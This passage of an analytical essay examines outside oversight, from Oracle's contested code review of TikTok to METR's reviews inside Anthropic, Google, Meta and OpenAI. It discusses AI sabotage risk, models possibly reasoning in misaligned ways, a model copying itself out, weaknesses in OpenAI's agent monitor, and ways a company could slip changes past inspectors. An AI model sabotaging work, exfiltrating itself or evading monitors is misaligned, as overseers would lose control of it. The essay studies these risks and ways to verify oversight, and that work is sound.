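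TikTok's expert witness, Steven Weber, replied that no software company achieves "perfect review" and that Oracle could reduce the risk substantially by concentrating on proposed changes. He added that monitors are meant for companies the government does not trust, and that the government had accepted one for ZTE, a Chinese company that had pleaded guilty to crimes. William Farrell, the subsidiary's security chief, said Oracle could start with the app on users' phones and leave code from outside developers until later, while automated tools scanned everything.

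The two sides also disagreed about how the talks had ended. Farrell said officials had promised more comments on the draft but never sent them, and had not granted two requests for a meeting with senior officials. Farrell also said the government had never raised several objections that Newman later made in court, including the narrow scope of the shutdown power. Newman said the government had kept in touch and asked follow-up questions until February 2023.

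TikTok had the stronger argument about whether code review must be perfect, because no inspector could approve any large program by Newman's standard. But reviewing the riskiest code first works best against accidental flaws. ByteDance could hide something in code that it expected Oracle to review last. TikTok's answers about code review also did not address heating, which inspectors can check only with records of who boosted which video and why.

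### What the courts decided

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would bar app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued, arguing among other things that the draft agreement would protect national security with less harm to free speech than the law would cause.

A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2024. In the opinion, which is in the U.S. Supreme Court record, the judges treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a matter of judgement rather than fact and deferred to the government. They said the result would be the same even if TikTok were right about every disputed fact. They also saw a constitutional problem in the draft agreement, because the power to shut TikTok down would involve officials in the daily running of a major communications platform.

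The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok. The court thought this might only reflect the limits of what officials could observe, and gave weight to evidence that ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's request. That reasoning makes sense for a security decision, but it means a clean record could not have helped TikTok much.

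In January 2025, the Supreme Court also upheld the law, with no dissents. It relied on the danger to users' data rather than the fear of manipulated videos, and did not require the government to accept TikTok's agreement in place of a sale. Neither court had to decide whether Oracle's inspections worked.

### Oracle as inspector and investor

ByteDance moved TikTok's US operations into a joint venture (TikTok USDS) in January 2026, after Trump had repeatedly delayed enforcing the law. American investors own most of the venture, which licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. Quartz (2026) reports that TikTok's global business, which ByteDance still controls, kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the US platform.

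Oracle became the venture's "Trusted Security Partner". PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that it is also one of three managing investors. The 2022 draft would have forbidden Oracle from holding both roles. If Oracle found that ByteDance had tampered with the algorithm, the news could reduce the value of its investment. That doesn't show that Oracle would hide such a finding, but the arrangement removed one of the draft's clearest safeguards against capture.

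It is unclear who inspects TikTok's source code. According to MEAWW's *Senator Ed Markey calls for investigation of TikTok joint venture*, TikTok said that Oracle would "review and validate source code on an ongoing basis". In a letter to Oracle on 29 May, Markey (2026) wrote that Oracle would only "assist" the TikTok joint venture's own reviewers. He asked for the contract and asked whether Oracle's employees would read the code themselves or only confirm that others had. Oracle had already refused his staff's requests for a briefing.

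In a second letter, to the joint venture, Markey (2026) described how ByteDance could evade inspection by hiding a malicious change in an urgent security update. The venture would then have to either release the update immediately or leave users exposed while engineers studied it. Markey also asked what "retraining" the algorithm on American data meant, since the venture had not said whether it would retrain the whole system or only parts of it.

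Markey wanted answers by 18 June, but neither company seems to have replied publicly. Americans know much less about what Oracle has found at TikTok than the British public learned about Huawei.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers also have a lot of software that changes quickly. The program that runs Larkfield's model may be small, but the systems that prepare its training data, control access to the weights and detect misuse could be very large. An outsider who tried to read all this code would probably fall behind, as Newman expected Oracle to. A monitor would do better to start with the few systems that enforce a promise, such as the one that stops a training run at 10^27 operations.

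Reading code would reveal even less about a large AI model than about TikTok, because engineers cannot read the model's weights line by line. TikTok's recommendation engine poses the same problem on a smaller scale, which is one reason the 2022 draft required it to be trained inside Oracle's cloud.

The problem with heating would also arise at Larkfield. Inspectors could see from the code that staff have a tool for running the unreleased model, but they would need reliable usage records to see what staff used it for.

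Any company that has to wait for approval would have trouble making urgent repairs. Larkfield could also describe a more capable version of its model as a security fix. One remedy would be to let emergency updates through immediately, but restrict them to the faulty component and switch them off automatically after, say, three days unless the inspectors approved them. Those terms could allow a quick fix to a login system but not a replacement set of model weights.

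The concern about foreign control mostly does not apply to American AI developers, which have no parent company that a rival government can secretly command. Their managers may still want to hide a breach for commercial reasons, but employees could report it, and US courts could demand the company's records. Much of the courts' deference to the government in TikTok's case rested on the threat from China, so judges might examine the government's reasons more closely if it rejected an American developer's monitoring plan. The government's rejection of TikTok's plan therefore doesn't show that a similar plan would be inadequate for Anthropic or OpenAI.

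### How to tell whether Oracle's reviews catch anything

Oracle could begin by publishing how many changes it reviewed, how many it blocked, how serious the faults were, and how many changes went live before review was complete. These figures would show how much work Oracle does, but they would be hard to interpret on their own. If Oracle found no malicious code, the code might be clean or the reviewers might have missed something.

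Testing Oracle with planted faults would provide better evidence. A government team could secretly insert harmless changes that imitate manipulation, such as a few lines of code that slightly lower the ranking of videos on one topic, and count how many Oracle finds. If it found 20 out of 20, outsiders could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of changes of that kind. But a real attacker might use methods the team had not thought of.

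A second inspector could help estimate how many flaws both miss. Suppose Oracle finds 30 flaws, the second inspector finds 20 in the same code, and 10 appear on both lists. Oracle has found half of the flaws the second inspector found. If it also found half of all the flaws in the code, there are about 60. The two inspectors together found 40, so both missed about 20. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to miss the same well-hidden flaws.

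Outsiders could also test the service directly by setting up thousands of artificial accounts with similar interests and checking whether videos on sensitive subjects became rarer after an update. An unusual pattern would not prove manipulation, but inspectors could use it to decide which changes to examine first. The 2022 draft would allow this, because it only prevented inspectors from relying on such evidence alone.

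## How much have evaluators inside AI companies been able to see and publish?

METR has published far more about what it found at Anthropic than Oracle has about TikTok. Over about a year, Anthropic showed METR more and more confidential data, but METR could publish less of the evidence behind its most important conclusions.

### The first reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) was its first review with deep access. It examined sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR the full report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and unredacted samples of test data. The company also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

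METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned to remove from its own report. METR considered how much was being removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and clearly marked, and METR found them reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more capable the newer models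 were than their predecessors. METR suggested summarising these, and Anthropic did. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that the whole argument depended on.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private. When METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it used a version that included passages missing from the public one.

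For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR had this kind of access at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would deliberately cause harm there. It tested internal models, read their chains of thought, and asked what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether the company's controls would let them. Each company received a private report but had no editorial control over the public one, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

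METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers know that they can see most of the evidence that mattered. METR could not make the same statement about its next big assessment.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's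 longer list of evidence, which includes measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than it expected but could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems. METR therefore studied Anthropic's research mainly through the company's own measurements and what its staff said about them.

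Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are clear ones whose results a computer can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that after October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. At 1.1 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have made about 13 months'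 worth of progress in a year, and at 2.9 times, almost three years' worth.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as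 very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon do so.

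Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Data on unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, and adding the most recent of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the data seem to have changed its mind.

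### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without disclosing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The topics it could not discuss include key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same amount of computation), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, in the table or the text. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. That matters because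 much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

| METR's finding | What the public can see | What the public has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Index scores, including those of internal models, and the range of estimates | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
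| AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up | Comments from staff and informal polls | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up | One calculated figure and some of the private wording | The rest of the private report |

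Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the missing details were commercially valuable and that competitors could use them to speed up their own research, Brinsa reports. The second reason is consistent with Amodei's wish to slow the industry down, because publishing a method for faster research would help every rival.

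In 2025, METR had found Anthropic's redactions justified. This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That makes its complaint more credible, but suggests it may have chosen its words carefully.

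The change of subject probably explains much of the difference between the two years. The 2025 review was about whether particular models were dangerous, and METR could support its answer largely with test results and observed behaviour. An evaluator measuring how fast a company's research is moving needs to know which methods work and how much they help, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. More access would not solve this problem, but a second evaluator could help by applying the four questions from 2025 to Anthropic's redactions of METR's work.

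### Just below a factor of two

METR's companion review, published on the same day, is the clearest example of what access adds. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

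Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

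The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, which would be small compared with the uncertainty in METR's own results, the true figure would have about a 46 per cent chance of being above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

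Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, and so had to rely on published evidence.

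In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted by Chan and Huamani).

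Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and allowing METR to quote from it. But the public waited about 12 weeks for the correction. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 24 weeks.

### Arguments over a number with hidden reasons

Outside researchers have begun to build on METR's published figures, and the redactions limit how far they can get.

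Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from training models with more computation and from software that uses the computation better. If the two had contributed equally, and the contribution from computation stayed the same, the contribution from software would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold rise. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly ten times, close to the 12 in Anthropic's informal polls.

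But Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers get faster, it has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same percentage, computing power accounts for 45 per cent of the growth in progress. After accounting for computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent.

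METR's confidence about training compute does not settle this disagreement, because Tadepalli is writing about computing power for experiments. If experiments are the limiting factor, a law restricting computing power for research could slow progress considerably, as Tadepalli proposes. METR may have seen data that would help settle the disagreement, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

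Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that they were necessary to get the assessment at all. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full assessment. They could then check METR's reasoning without Anthropic having to show it to competitors.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Some of the most useful evidence at a company is what its employees know, and they can lose their jobs for sharing it. On 1 October 2026, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

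OpenAI said three safety researchers it dismissed had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, while the company said it dismissed them over a "breach of trust". Both accusations could be true, because an employee may report a real danger by breaking a confidentiality rule that the company has good reasons for.

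Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees another reason, besides the terms of Apollo's pilot, not to approach an outside evaluator without permission.

Approved interviews reduce that risk for employees, but employees may still hold back. The 15 or so Anthropic staff who spoke to METR could explain what the company's measurements meant, and evidently felt free to disagree about the causes of the speed-up. They might have been more guarded about a manager who had skipped a safety test. For its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the documents behind it, but the company would not know about employees who were too frightened to complain, as those at Con Edison had been.

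A company could give all employees written permission to answer an evaluator's questions, including about confidential matters, and the evaluator would remain bound by its own duty of secrecy. The company could still remove trade secrets from the published findings, but it would not control what the evaluator learned.

### Claims that nobody has been placed to check

No evaluator has yet been able to confirm that a company has kept control of its model weights, declared all its training runs, or handed over complete records.

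The 2025 review came closest to the first of these. It covered nine dangers, including that a model might copy itself out of the company and run on its own, and METR agreed that Opus 4 added little to that risk. But that judgement did not establish which people could copy the weights or whether anyone had.

METR's figures on training compute came from Anthropic. To rule out an undeclared run, METR would have needed an independent count of the company's chips, including rented ones, and evidence of what those chips were being used for. METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That examination would have been a useful test of Amodei's call for more time for safety work, because a company can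 publicly favour safety while giving it very little computing power.

Confirming that records are complete is just as hard. If Larkfield had built 12 internal models and given METR accurate scores for only 11, METR's chart of progress might still look normal. An evaluator who could read internal messages might come across a mention of the twelfth model, but one who received only the files they had asked for probably would not. The METR staff now working at Anthropic are better placed to notice such an omission than the outsiders at OpenAI.

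In October, METR reported the weaknesses that it and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues again studied AI's ability to do AI research, but they tested only public models. They found that the models were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, which makes internal data more valuable. The next findings from inside a company may come from OpenAI's pilots, though Transluce and Apollo are unlikely to finish theirs before 2027. The agreed scopes of the four pilots do not include custody of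 the weights or a search for undeclared training runs.
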